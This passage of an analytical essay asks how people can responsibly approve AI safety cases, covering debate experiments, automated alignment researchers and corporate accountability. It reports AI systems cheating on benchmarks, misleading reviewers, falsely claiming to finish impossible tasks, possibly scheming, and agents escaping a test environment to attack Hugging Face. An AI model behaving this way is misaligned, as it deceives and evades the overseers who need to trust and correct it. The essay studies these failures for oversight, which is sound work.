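| Several people judged the debate and voted | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Several people voted, weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gains from debate and from both kinds of voting were statistically significant. However, the people who judged debates alone started well below the 50% accuracy expected from guessing. Guessing again would probably have raised their accuracy to about 50%, so their final accuracy, less than eight points above chance, is more informative than their gain. People who were at least 85% confident after reading a debate did better, but a quarter of them were still wrong.

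Groups did no better in their final answers after discussing a debate (62.2%) than they had before the discussion (63.0%). A company with several approvers might therefore benefit from collecting their verdicts separately before they meet.

AI judges were less reliable. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading debates, but Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. In panels of copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones, while panels of different models showed the opposite pattern. Developers would need AI judges for most training debates because people couldn't read them all, so these failures also affect the safety case sketched by Buhl and colleagues.

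These participants had no files to open and could only weigh one argument against another, while the judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment saw quotations from the story. This may explain part of the gap between 57.6% and 88%, although the questions and participants also differed. An approver's position is more like that of Khan and colleagues' judges if the debate ends with a log that anyone can read, and more like that of Carro and colleagues' participants if it ends with an opinion.

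### Wider gaps between judge and debater

The debaters' advantage over the judge will probably grow. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how a wider gap would affect oversight in four games between language models. They used Elo ratings, a chess system in which a player rated 400 points higher should win about ten games out of eleven. For each game, they measured how performance changed with a model's general ability and fitted curves to the results. They then used the curves to predict how often an overseer would succeed against an opponent rated 400 points higher.

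| Game | Predicted success of the overseer |
|---|---|
| Debate: judge which side is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia: identify the hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code: find a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames: stop an AI system from escaping in a simulation | 9.4% |

Debate looks by far the best, but a judge who tossed a coin would succeed 50% of the time. Success rates fall further as the gap widens, and debate's approaches 50%.

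The predictions allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Smaller gaps in strength make each step easier, but every step must succeed. If each of three steps succeeds 80% of the time, all three succeed only 51% of the time.

The debate game also produced a more encouraging result. On most of the question sets, more capable models were better judges, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading the judge. That favours debate if AI systems do the judging, but a human approver doesn't improve with each new generation of models. The models were also from 2025 or earlier and were playing a role assigned by the researchers. Engels and colleagues note that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge instead of opposing each other.

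Training could make debaters more honest or better at manipulation. According to a survey by Carro and colleagues, Wells and colleagues found in 2026 that training with a weaker judge improved accuracy in mathematics but also taught debaters to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues found in the same year that debate training made a model less likely to cheat for rewards than a standard method of training on AI feedback did.

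### When the small questions are hard too

The judge in the worked example was lucky that the dispute came down to a log, which could be checked. Bob might instead have disputed the claim that forty volunteers try as hard as a determined attacker. Alice could split that into claims about the volunteers' pay, time and training, but someone would eventually have to decide, without a similar record to check, how much money makes a volunteer as persistent as a terrorist.

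Bowkis and colleagues object that existing scalable oversight methods assume one person can give a clear and correct answer to each small question, but experts will still disagree about some of the questions behind a safety assessment. Their example is how much an experiment on a model deliberately trained to misbehave reveals about whether the next model is scheming. If the judge gets that wrong, every conclusion that relies on the experiment may be wrong too. They also object that debate has no good way to recombine probabilities that depend on one another.

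They accept that splitting a question can still help, as long as people can judge each part more reliably than the whole. It is surely easier to say whether a volunteer's pay was a serious incentive than whether a model is safe. It is unknown whether most questions in alignment research can be split into parts that people judge more reliably.

Even if the parts are easier on average, the debaters choose which part the judge sees. Suppose the judge would rule correctly on 950 of the 1,000 end points. A dishonest Bob who knows the judge's weaknesses can still defeat a sound case by steering the debate to one of the other 50. A dishonest Alice can likewise build her argument around a flaw that the judge won't recognise. The judge's accuracy on a random sample of end points would therefore be a poor guide to their accuracy in a debate.

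There are some partial remedies. Buhl and colleagues suggest letting debaters block questions on which people are likely to be biased. Voudouris and colleagues, whose work Carro and colleagues tested, argue that a diverse jury would be harder to exploit than one judge. The gains from voting are consistent with this argument, although the debaters in that experiment didn't know what the judges believed and weren't trained to exploit them.

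### What an approver could truthfully claim

After a debate, an approver has verified only the end points and splits they personally checked, not the whole safety case. They also know that the claim survived an opponent with a reason to defeat it, but how strongly this supports the claim depends on how often such debates reach the right verdict.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the case has a fatal flaw, and judges are equally accurate whether the case is sound or flawed. If they are right 57.6% of the time, as in Carro and colleagues' single-judge debates, a win for Alice lowers the chance of a flaw only to 7.6%. At 65.3%, the accuracy of weighted voting, it falls to 5.6%. At 88%, the figure from Khan and colleagues, it falls to 1.5%. None of these experiments used safety cases, so a developer would have to measure how accurate judges are in its own debates by planting flaws in safety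 cases, as in an auditing game.

With such a measurement, an approver might write:

> I have not verified that the suite would have revealed the capability. An AI system that we rewarded for refuting this claim had access to all the files and chose which points to dispute. I checked those points and ruled against the system. In 50 earlier debates with known answers, the same systems and I reached the right verdict 43 times.

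Those 43 correct verdicts would suggest 86% accuracy, but with only 50 debates the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 73% to 94%. The approver would also need some evidence that the opponent was trying to win before they could honestly write the second sentence.

If the debate ended on a question of judgement, the statement should include the question and the approver's answer. For example, if the approver writes "I decided that paid volunteers were an adequate substitute for a determined attacker", other people can see exactly what to challenge, and someone who has studied real attackers may know that the judgement is wrong.

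## Approving on the tested reliability of the AI that wrote the case

Patients can rarely judge an operation for themselves, but they can ask how many of the surgeon's earlier patients recovered. Similarly, if nobody can check a safety case, the approver could check how reliable the AI system that wrote it has been at this kind of work, and sign if it has been reliable enough.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) distinguishes evaluating a piece of work from evaluating the process that produced it. A reader can check the accuracy of a string theory textbook by working through the equations, or by looking into the authors' reputations and the peer review. Most real judgements combine the two. A manager's code review may catch honest mistakes but miss a bug that an employee has hidden on purpose, so the review gives more assurance when the manager also has good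 reason to trust the employee.

### A model trusted more than its makers

Alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team and earlier co-led a similar team at OpenAI, wants AI to take over most of this work. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* quotes him as aiming for a model that is as good at this research as people are "and that we trust more than ourselves to do this research well". He thinks this is much easier than aligning AI systems smarter than people.

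In the podcast interview *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (AXRP, 2023), Leike described how the change might happen. People would hand AI systems one type of task after another until the systems did 99% or 99.9% of the tasks, which could multiply research output by as much as 1,000. But people who do only one task in 1,000 can't check the other 999 in any detail, so the plan depends on trusting the AI systems.

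Carlsmith supports automating safety research because he thinks making superintelligent AI safe could take an enormous amount of work. If AI speeds up the development of more powerful systems while safety research still depends on human labor, people will probably run out of time. He doesn't think automation has to mean "hand-off", his term for the point where people no longer play a meaningful role in keeping the research safe and sound. People could keep evaluating the work and step in when they find a problem. However, an approver who signs every safety case because they are unable to detect problems has arguably handed off already.

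Some supporters of a full handover say the AI system must be more capable than the people it replaces in every skill the task requires, and at least as trustworthy, meaning that it behaves in use as it did in tests. It doesn't have to be perfect, since human reviewers also make mistakes and sometimes act in their own interests. This is a fair reply to the objection that AI systems make errors. But comparing the two requires error rates for both, and nobody knows how often people, let alone AI systems, get an overall safety assessment wrong.

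### What a track record would have to show

A surgeon's record is useful because other people can see whether the patients recovered, and because the earlier operations resemble the next one. An AI system can build a similar record on tasks with known answers. For instance, a developer could plant errors in old safety cases and see how many the system finds.

Planted errors may be unlike real ones, so Bowkis and colleagues also suggest testing the system on research that people completed after the end date of its training data. The developer would give the system the notes, code and meeting records from partway through a project and compare its next steps with those the researchers took. Questions that required judgement during the project would now have known answers. Developers could also remove a year or two of research from the training data and see whether the model rediscovers the results.

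These tests are expensive, so there will probably be few of them. The developer also has to count the system's wrong conclusions, because a system that rediscovers eight real findings but confidently announces 20 false ones would be a poor choice for writing safety cases.

The approver also needs to know whether the system reports its failures, because a system that reports only its successes will seem more reliable than it is. The developer can test this by including some impossible tasks and checking whether the system reports that it failed.

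The hardest thing to show is that the system behaves the same way when nobody can check its answers. Bowkis and colleagues propose using tasks that an expert can judge but a non-expert can't. A developer could have the system work for a chemist on some tasks and for a non-chemist on similar ones, then have a second chemist mark everything. If the system makes more errors for the non-chemist, it may be taking advantage of weak supervision. The test works only if the system can't tell that an expert will eventually check its work. AI systems doing research might also underperform on purpose, so a weak result doesn't always mean the system lacks ability.

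### Anthropic's automated researchers

AI systems already have a record on one kind of alignment research. For *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a team including Anthropic researchers built automated alignment researchers from Claude Opus 4.8 and set them to work on ten faults in small open models:

- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken belief
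- complying with harmful requests disguised by a jailbreak
- obeying instructions hidden in data (prompt injection)
- seeking power
- deception
- making claims that a source doesn't support
- social bias
- revealing private information
- reward hacking, or exploiting a flaw in how someone measures success
- concealing uncertainty

Five automated researchers worked in parallel on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results. A monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, checked the code. The researcher then trained the small model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored it on three to five benchmarks (standard tests) for that fault.

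The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved. A method that raised a model from 60% to 80%, for example, scored 0.5 because it closed half the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined the scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together before taking a root, so a method that failed to improve on even one benchmark scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

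The automated researchers made progress on all ten faults. The top method for each also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the researchers had never seen. The gains carried over to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large. In simulated conversations run by Petri, an automated auditing tool, the trained models behaved better on almost every fault. Much of the problem could remain, though. In two runs on sycophancy, the full set-up closed 23% and 29% of the gap.

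For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. They had up to eight hours for each idea. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The automated researchers cost about $4 an hour to run, while the people received $150.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The people couldn't see their results and try again, while the automated researchers' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. When many methods get noisy scores, the highest score usually reflects luck as well as quality. Chen and colleagues conclude that AI systems can supply promising methods for people to refine, on a scale that people can't match. They don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

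### Cheating, and the limits of the result

Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, a researcher resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping that random variation would raise its score. In ten, the training data imitated a benchmark, and in eight, a researcher tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. Some attempts fell into more than one of these categories. One researcher planned to copy the form of a sycophancy test and wrote, "I can defend it as a generic pressure pattern".

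Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its fault, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked. None became the method that Chen and colleagues reported. This is somewhat reassuring for an approver, but the 2.4% rate includes only cheating that an automated monitor flagged and Opus 4.8 then confirmed. If these two checks caught 40% of the cheating, the true rate would be about 6%. Chen and colleagues also note that these systems did little to avoid detection, and that a system that pursued high scores more aggressively might tamper with the scoring or report only its best runs.

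They limit their conclusion to faults that people already know how to measure. Their automated researchers could improve because a program reported after each attempt whether the score had risen. Nobody has a benchmark for a fault that hasn't appeared yet, or for one too rare to show up in weaker models. Some faults may appear only when a model has been working for days, which would make each attempt slow and expensive. Tasks that are hard to supervise have no trustworthy score.

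Carlsmith's classification of research helps show how far this record is from what an approver needs. He calls the easiest kind to evaluate "number go up", because success means improving a measurement. Next is normal science, where people can test ideas by experiment or check the mathematics, and the hardest is conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. The automated researchers did "number go up" research, and nobody asked them to say whether the models they had trained were safe. Carlsmith regards a safety case as at least partly conceptual, because someone has to combine varied evidence into an accurate estimate of risk.

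### When the task can't be done

An AI system asked to write a safety case for an unsafe model has been given an impossible task, and it should report that no sound case exists. Its behaviour on other impossible tasks is therefore some evidence of whether it would do so.

The available results are not encouraging. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time. Bowkis and colleagues also cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 falsely claims to have completed such a task 29% of the time. These figures don't show which model is more honest, because one measures attempts to cheat and the other measures false claims. They suggest that a system with a good record on ordinary tasks can behave much worse when it can't succeed.

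Suppose 10% of the models that a developer wants to release are unsafe, and the AI system always delivers a case when the model is safe. If it also delivers a convincing case for 29% of the unsafe ones, the chance that a model with a finished case is unsafe is

0.1 × 0.29 / (0.1 × 0.29 + 0.9) ≈ 3.1%

At 45% it would be 4.8%. The approver learns something from the system not giving up, but much less than if it always admitted failure. Both rates come from coding, where a test program or a person can often expose the cheating. A false safety case might be harder to expose.

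Claude Opus 4.8, which is newer than either of these models, had a far lower rate of detected cheating (2.4%) in Chen and colleagues' study, but its tasks there were possible, and it could usually get a higher score by doing more honest work. A developer would have to give Opus 4.8 the same impossible tasks as its predecessor to find out whether it is more honest.

A system can also mislead people without intending to. Transformer describes users of Claude Opus 4.5 who spotted glaring problems that it had failed to mention but identified at once when asked. It also reports a study in which language models tended to rate their own actions as safer and more correct than they were. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, blames part of this on training that rewards successful results. He told Transformer that such training "incentivizes not pointing out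 issues in your own work", because admitting a problem lowers the reward. An approver should therefore ask the system directly what is wrong with its case, preferably in a new session.

### From checkable work to uncheckable work

People can score an AI system only on work they can check, but the approver wants to rely on it for work they can't. This limits what the approver can infer from the system's record, just as five hundred successful knee replacements are weak evidence of how well a surgeon's first heart transplant will go.

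Bowkis and colleagues distinguish between a true task, which people want done, and a training proxy, an easier task that people can score. In their example, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, and the proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty tests. Perfect predictions would not show whether a system had learned what makes models honest, because if those tests mostly measure politeness, it could score just as well by learning to predict politeness.

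More testing on the proxy doesn't solve this. Suppose the system answers 300 checkable questions without an error, so its error rate on them is probably below 1%. The approver thinks there is a 90% chance that this reliability carries over to the uncheckable questions. If it doesn't, the system gets 30% of them wrong. The approver should then expect an error rate of up to

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.9%

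Another 2,700 correct answers would lower the 1% to 0.1%, but the total would fall only to 3.1%, because the other 3% comes from the approver's doubt about the link between the two kinds of question. Only evidence about that link can reduce the 3%. Both the 90% and the 30% are guesses.

Researchers can get some of that evidence by testing the system on harder tasks than those it was trained on. Carlsmith imagines physics problems at three levels of difficulty, where people can check answers only at the first two. Researchers train a system on level 1 and test it on level 2. If it does well, they have some reason to expect it to do well on level 3, but they have to assume that the step from level 2 to level 3 is like the step from level 1 to level 2. That assumption could fail if level 3 is the first to require a skill the system lacks, or the first where a wrong answer would fool the person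 marking it.

Carlsmith warns that this method doesn't work on a scheming model, which could answer honestly at levels 1 and 2 because people can check its answers there. He hopes interpretability could help. If researchers could see that a system was trying to give its best answer, they would have grounds to trust the answer even if they couldn't follow it. Current tools can't reliably show that a system is trying to do this.

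Chen and colleagues' study offers some direct evidence about generalisation, or how training on one task affects behaviour on others. When the automated researchers improved a model's score on several varied benchmarks, the gains carried over to one they hadn't seen, but gains from working on only one benchmark did not. Training on varied tasks therefore seems to help, at least when the new task is fairly similar. Chen and colleagues could discover this because they also had a score for the unseen benchmark, whereas an approver has no such score for the judgement that matters most.

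Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to link a system's record on easier tasks to its reliability on the true task. Researchers could develop a theory of generalisation good enough to predict how a system will behave on tasks they can't score. They could also get better at judging the true task itself, perhaps through debate. If this is too slow and expensive to do for every case, checking a few could still show whether the system's record on easier tasks is a good guide, and the approver could then rely on that record for the rest.

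Carlsmith is reassured that companies want AI to do many other things that are hard to evaluate, such as devising business strategies, which gives them a strong incentive to learn how to evaluate such work. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* objects that success in other work eventually affects something measurable, such as revenue, while people can evaluate alignment only through their own judgement, which may be faulty. Carlsmith accepts that the stakes differ, because a company can try again if a flawed method ruins a training run, but might not be able to if a flawed safety case leads to a catastrophe.

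His answer is to first automate the research that people can test, then use it to improve their methods for evaluating the rest. For example, automated researchers could run thousands of experiments on which kinds of training carry over to harder tasks. This order seems sensible because people could check each result. They would still have to extrapolate from the hardest task they can check to the first one they can't.

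### A chain of models

Trust in one model may not be enough, because developers keep replacing models with more capable ones. In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues criticise, people first establish that an initial model isn't scheming. That model then helps produce the evidence that its successor isn't scheming, and each successor does the same for the next. Supporters hope that if each model is only slightly more capable than the last, the current model will always be able to do the extra research needed.

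For each assessment, the approver then needs to know whether the next model is scheming and whether its research will be reliable enough to support a calibrated assessment of the model after it. A well-meaning model could still be too unreliable because it makes mistakes that nobody notices.

One experiment resembles a link in this chain. Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, before it had received most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a set of about 2,400 training examples that raised the early version's score on a Petri audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The audit covered only the ten faults that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix, so the result doesn't show that the model was nearly as well aligned in general as the released version. Sonnet 5 also didn't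 have to decide whether the model it helped train was safe.

Small risks add up over a long chain. If each handover has a 95% chance of going well and they are independent, the chance that ten in a row go well is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

A 90% chance of getting through all ten handovers would require each one to have about a 99% chance of success. The handovers may not be independent, since the models share training methods and people assess them in similar ways. If one shared assumption decided the outcome of all ten, the chance of getting through would be 95%, but the nine later assessments would provide no extra reassurance.

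Supporters can reply that mistakes need not be permanent, because a later model may be better at finding faults and may correct one it inherited. Suppose each handover from a sound model has a 5% chance of producing a flawed one, and each handover from a flawed model has some chance of correcting the flaw.

| Chance of correcting a flaw at each handover | Chance that the model after ten handovers is sound |
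|---|---|
| 0% | 60% |
| 5% | 67% |
| 20% | 81% |
| 50% | 91% |

Correction makes the last model in the chain much less likely to be flawed, but it doesn't change the 40% chance that at least one of the ten models is flawed. That chance may be acceptable if the flaw is a tendency to overstate experimental results, but it could be disastrous if the flawed model can do serious harm before it is replaced.

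The chance of correction also depends on the kind of flaw. A later model could probably find an ordinary statistical error by repeating the analysis. It is less likely to notice a blind spot that it shares with the model that trained it, and a scheming model would have a reason to preserve its own flaw in its successors. Transformer compares the process to the telephone game, because an instruction to check work carefully might gradually turn into one to make the work look carefully checked. Keeping some people or differently trained models in the chain would improve the chance of catching such a change.

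Early successes may make approvers less careful. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* warns that the first handovers may seem fine and leave little margin for error if the method suddenly fails. Under the 5% convention, nine successful handovers are consistent with a failure rate as high as 28% per handover, even though the record would look impressive. That figure holds only if someone would have noticed a failure among the nine.

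## Placing responsibility in institutions rather than in one reader's understanding

A person or an organisation has to answer for releasing a model on the strength of an AI system's work, however reliable that system has been. On the institutional view, an approval can be responsible even if the approver hasn't verified everything, as long as someone has to answer for the decision, others can penalise them if it was a bad one, and somebody has the power to reverse it.

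*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the political scientist Mark Bovens, gives a widely used definition of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a board, a court or a regulator. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. By this definition, a chief executive who understands half of a safety case may be accountable for approving it, while an engineer who understands it perfectly but answers to nobody isn't.

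### Knowledge that depends on other people

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig discussed a physics paper with 99 authors. No one person could have built the equipment, collected the data and examined the 2.5 million photographs that the experiment required. Some authors would not even have known how their colleagues had arrived at a particular number. If knowing something requires having the evidence yourself, none of the 99 knew what their paper reported. Hardwig thought we must either accept that people can know things through evidence that others hold, or say that only the group knows them.

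He concluded that it is often more rational to trust an expert than to think for yourself. If you have good reason to believe that a virologist has good evidence for a claim, you have good reason to believe the claim. A chief executive who refused to rely on the virologist would be relying on their own judgment in a field where they are less qualified.

Hardwig argued in *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991) that this trust depends on the expert being truthful, competent, conscientious and realistic about the limits of their own knowledge. An approver can look for evidence of all four qualities in a human colleague. In an AI system, competence is the easiest to measure, and developers have found AI systems cheating on impossible tasks, which gives some reason to doubt the other three.

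The physicists also had careers to lose if they invented data. When an AI system does work that a colleague would have done, somebody else has to answer for that work. Hardwig's argument is therefore a good defence of relying on a well-run group of people, but it doesn't show that an approver may rely on whatever such a group hands over.

### What executives certify

Company law already asks executives to sign for work they haven't checked. After accounting frauds at the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. Section 302 of the Act requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to certify each annual and quarterly report. They attest that:

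- they have reviewed the report
- as far as they know, it contains no untrue statement of a material fact and no omission that makes it misleading
- as far as they know, the accounts fairly present the company's finances in all material respects
- they are responsible for the company's internal controls (procedures for preventing and catching errors, such as requiring two people to approve a payment) and have evaluated how well these work
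- they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about any significant weakness in the controls, and about any fraud by managers or by staff with a significant role in them.

Officers who certify a financial report don't attest that they have checked the transactions or that the accounts contain no errors. An officer who certifies a report knowing that it breaks the rules can face a fine of $1 million and ten years in prison, or $5 million and 20 years if they did so wilfully.

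Many companies also ask managers to sign for their own parts of the accounts, so the executives rely on dozens of other signatures when they sign. A developer could do the same. In the toxin example, a chemist would sign for the marking and an engineer for the test code. The chief executive would certify that these people were competent, that the review procedures had worked, and that the safety case disclosed every serious doubt the executive knew of. The executive could truthfully certify all of this without being able to follow the chemistry. But somebody would still have to sign for the safety case as a whole.

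The words "as far as they know" can also protect an executive who should have known more. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive charged under the Act. Five of his former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to taking part in a fraud of about $2.7 billion. Scrushy said they had kept it from him, and in 2005 a jury acquitted him. Four years later, a judge in a civil case found him responsible and ordered him to pay nearly $2.9 billion.

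Certifying procedures works better for financial accounts than it would for AI safety, because outsiders hold records that can expose false ones. An auditor can ask a company's bank how much cash the company has, but nobody outside the developer holds a comparable record of whether a model is scheming.

### Who approves frontier models

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions.

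On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed a more demanding procedure for reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

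Bu Shuqing (卜淑情), in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes how approval would work:

1. The training team writes the safety case.
2. Someone from another team writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the case and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to reply.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head of safety, the chief scientist, and a head or vice-president of research, and any one of them can veto the run.
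4. The leaders in charge of the run answer for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and this counts in their performance reviews.
5. The Safety and Security Committee can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check it.
6. If a new problem might invalidate the case, a plan for pausing every affected run takes effect.

OpenAI said it was still putting these steps into practice. They also apply only to training, not to internal use or public release (The Indian Express, *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*).

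Three vetoes are better than one if the people who hold them look at different things. If three leaders each have an independent 30% chance of noticing a fatal flaw, at least one of them will notice it 66% of the time. If all three read the same summary and it leaves the flaw out, the extra vetoes add nothing. More vetoes also stop more sound projects. If each leader independently blocks one sound project in ten, together they would block 27% of them.

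In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) extended safety reviews to three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model has to pass a review to reach the next stage. OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board committee. The word "may" leaves it unclear which decisions the group has to review.

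The committee can halt releases. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit company, explains that the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured this power. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified that it had formally requested a delay twice and had caused other delays by asking for more data. But its members are part-time, and the campaign found no public evidence that they have their own staff for this work. Kolter was the only director of the nonprofit who didn't also sit on the company's board.

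A committee can't reverse a decision it hasn't been told about, and the campaign could not establish what the committee knew before OpenAI's most serious incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 27 June, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". After agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed testing three days later.

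OpenAI has since shown that it can refuse a release by scrapping the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra in September after internal tests. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to act without permission, according to a Wall Street Journal interview quoted in the newsletter thezvi. OpenAI had measured both problems, which made this refusal easier than one based on doubts about a safety argument.

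Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer made the release decision for Claude Opus 4.6. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison on LessWrong, lists escalation to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a body with power to appoint Anthropic directors) for high-risk cases, though this may have changed when Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. The same comparison quotes Google DeepMind's plan, in which "appropriate corporate governance bodies", "such as" two safety councils "and/or" a compliance council, would approve the response to a model that reaches an alert threshold. An outsider can't tell from that wording which of the three would be accountable for the decision.

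### Duties that nobody publicly owns

Researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI, an AI safety organisation, looked for gaps of this kind in how developers oversee their own coding agents. They used material published by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to describe a typical developer, then analysed it with three safety methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. These methods can reveal failures that occur even when every part works correctly.

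Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* reports that several important duties had no publicly named owner. These included assessing catastrophic risk from internal use, which Californian law requires, and deciding whether to pause or restrict a model. The researchers also found a named role that could approve temporary use of a model before an audit was complete, but none that could withdraw the approval.

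The researchers used only public descriptions, so somebody inside each company may well hold these duties. But if the company doesn't disclose who that is, an outside body is little better able to hold anyone accountable than if nobody had the duties. The researchers suggest publishing summary indicators and giving the full operating data to a designated auditor, such as a national AI safety institute.

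They also found a weakness that naming an owner wouldn't fix. A coding agent submits its work with an account of what it did and why. The human reviewer tends to accept the intention stated there, so the review is less independent than it seems. Over several months, reviewers also come to judge what looks normal by the agent's own code and tests. If the agent consistently misses some kind of error, its tests will probably miss it too.

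A warning may also come after someone has already accepted the code. OpenAI has an AI model monitor about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, but its reviews arrive about 30 minutes later. At Anthropic, people review roughly 30 summaries a week. An executive might truthfully certify that "every change passed human review" while relying largely on what the agents had written about themselves.

### Outside assessors

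Executives who certify their company's procedures need someone else to test those procedures. METR and Redwood Research piloted such a review at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI accompanied the researchers on site and lent them devices that never left the building.

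Researchers found several weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. OpenAI said it had fixed all those affecting the safeguards it uses, but the researchers had not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The company could redact sensitive information, and the researchers couldn't independently disclose what it had removed. A reader of the summary therefore has good evidence that the weaknesses existed but must rely on OpenAI's claim that it fixed them.

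Assessors, like approvers, can face more material than they can check themselves. METR and Redwood researchers separately investigated the Hugging Face attack, spending a total of six days on site. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes their admission that there was so much material that they "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents", whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

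In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company signed agreements with four organisations. The table is based on the terms quoted by thezvi and Mother Jones.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI chooses which staff the assessors can speak to |
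| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers one run, less than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Lasts six weeks; no public results about models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | The internal activity of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo has the most detailed terms. Six of its people will work inside OpenAI for four months and assess four claims:

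1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers.
2. Strong evaluations and simulated attacks do not elicit subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable.

The third claim depends heavily on the fourth. If a model could hide its reasoning, a clean record of internal use would show only that nobody had noticed an attempt.

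Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but can't ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions, which is a clear improvement on the summer pilot. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

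Critics say that all this falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Employees help assessors find their blind spots, she said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mother Jones also objects that OpenAI can approve individual members of some teams. (Its parent company has sued OpenAI.)

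thezvi points out that none of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety procedures, which may be the most serious gap for the institutional view. The organisations will produce useful evidence about models, tests and safeguards, but no outside auditor will check an executive's certification that the company's procedures worked.

### Releasing models by rule

Continuous assurance means updating the case for a system as new evidence arrives. One continuous assurance framework, presented at the AI research conference AAAI-26 in January 2026, replaces human approval with an automated release rule. Under such a rule, software might release a model when its test results meet a set standard and withdraw it when they no longer do.

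This has some appeal because software doesn't get tired, and it applies the same standard the day before a launch as it did six months earlier. It can also act within seconds, while a committee of part-time directors may take days to meet.

But a developer can get a bad model past a fixed rule by trying repeatedly. Suppose the software releases any model that gives no harmful answers in 3,000 random tests, which should limit the rate of harmful answers to about 0.1%. A model with twice that rate has only a 0.25% chance of passing, but if the developer submits 100 slightly different models that are equally bad, the chance that at least one passes is 22%. Anthropic's automated researchers did much the same when they resubmitted unchanged methods. A human reviewer might question the hundredth attempt, but the software would flag it only if someone had programmed it to.

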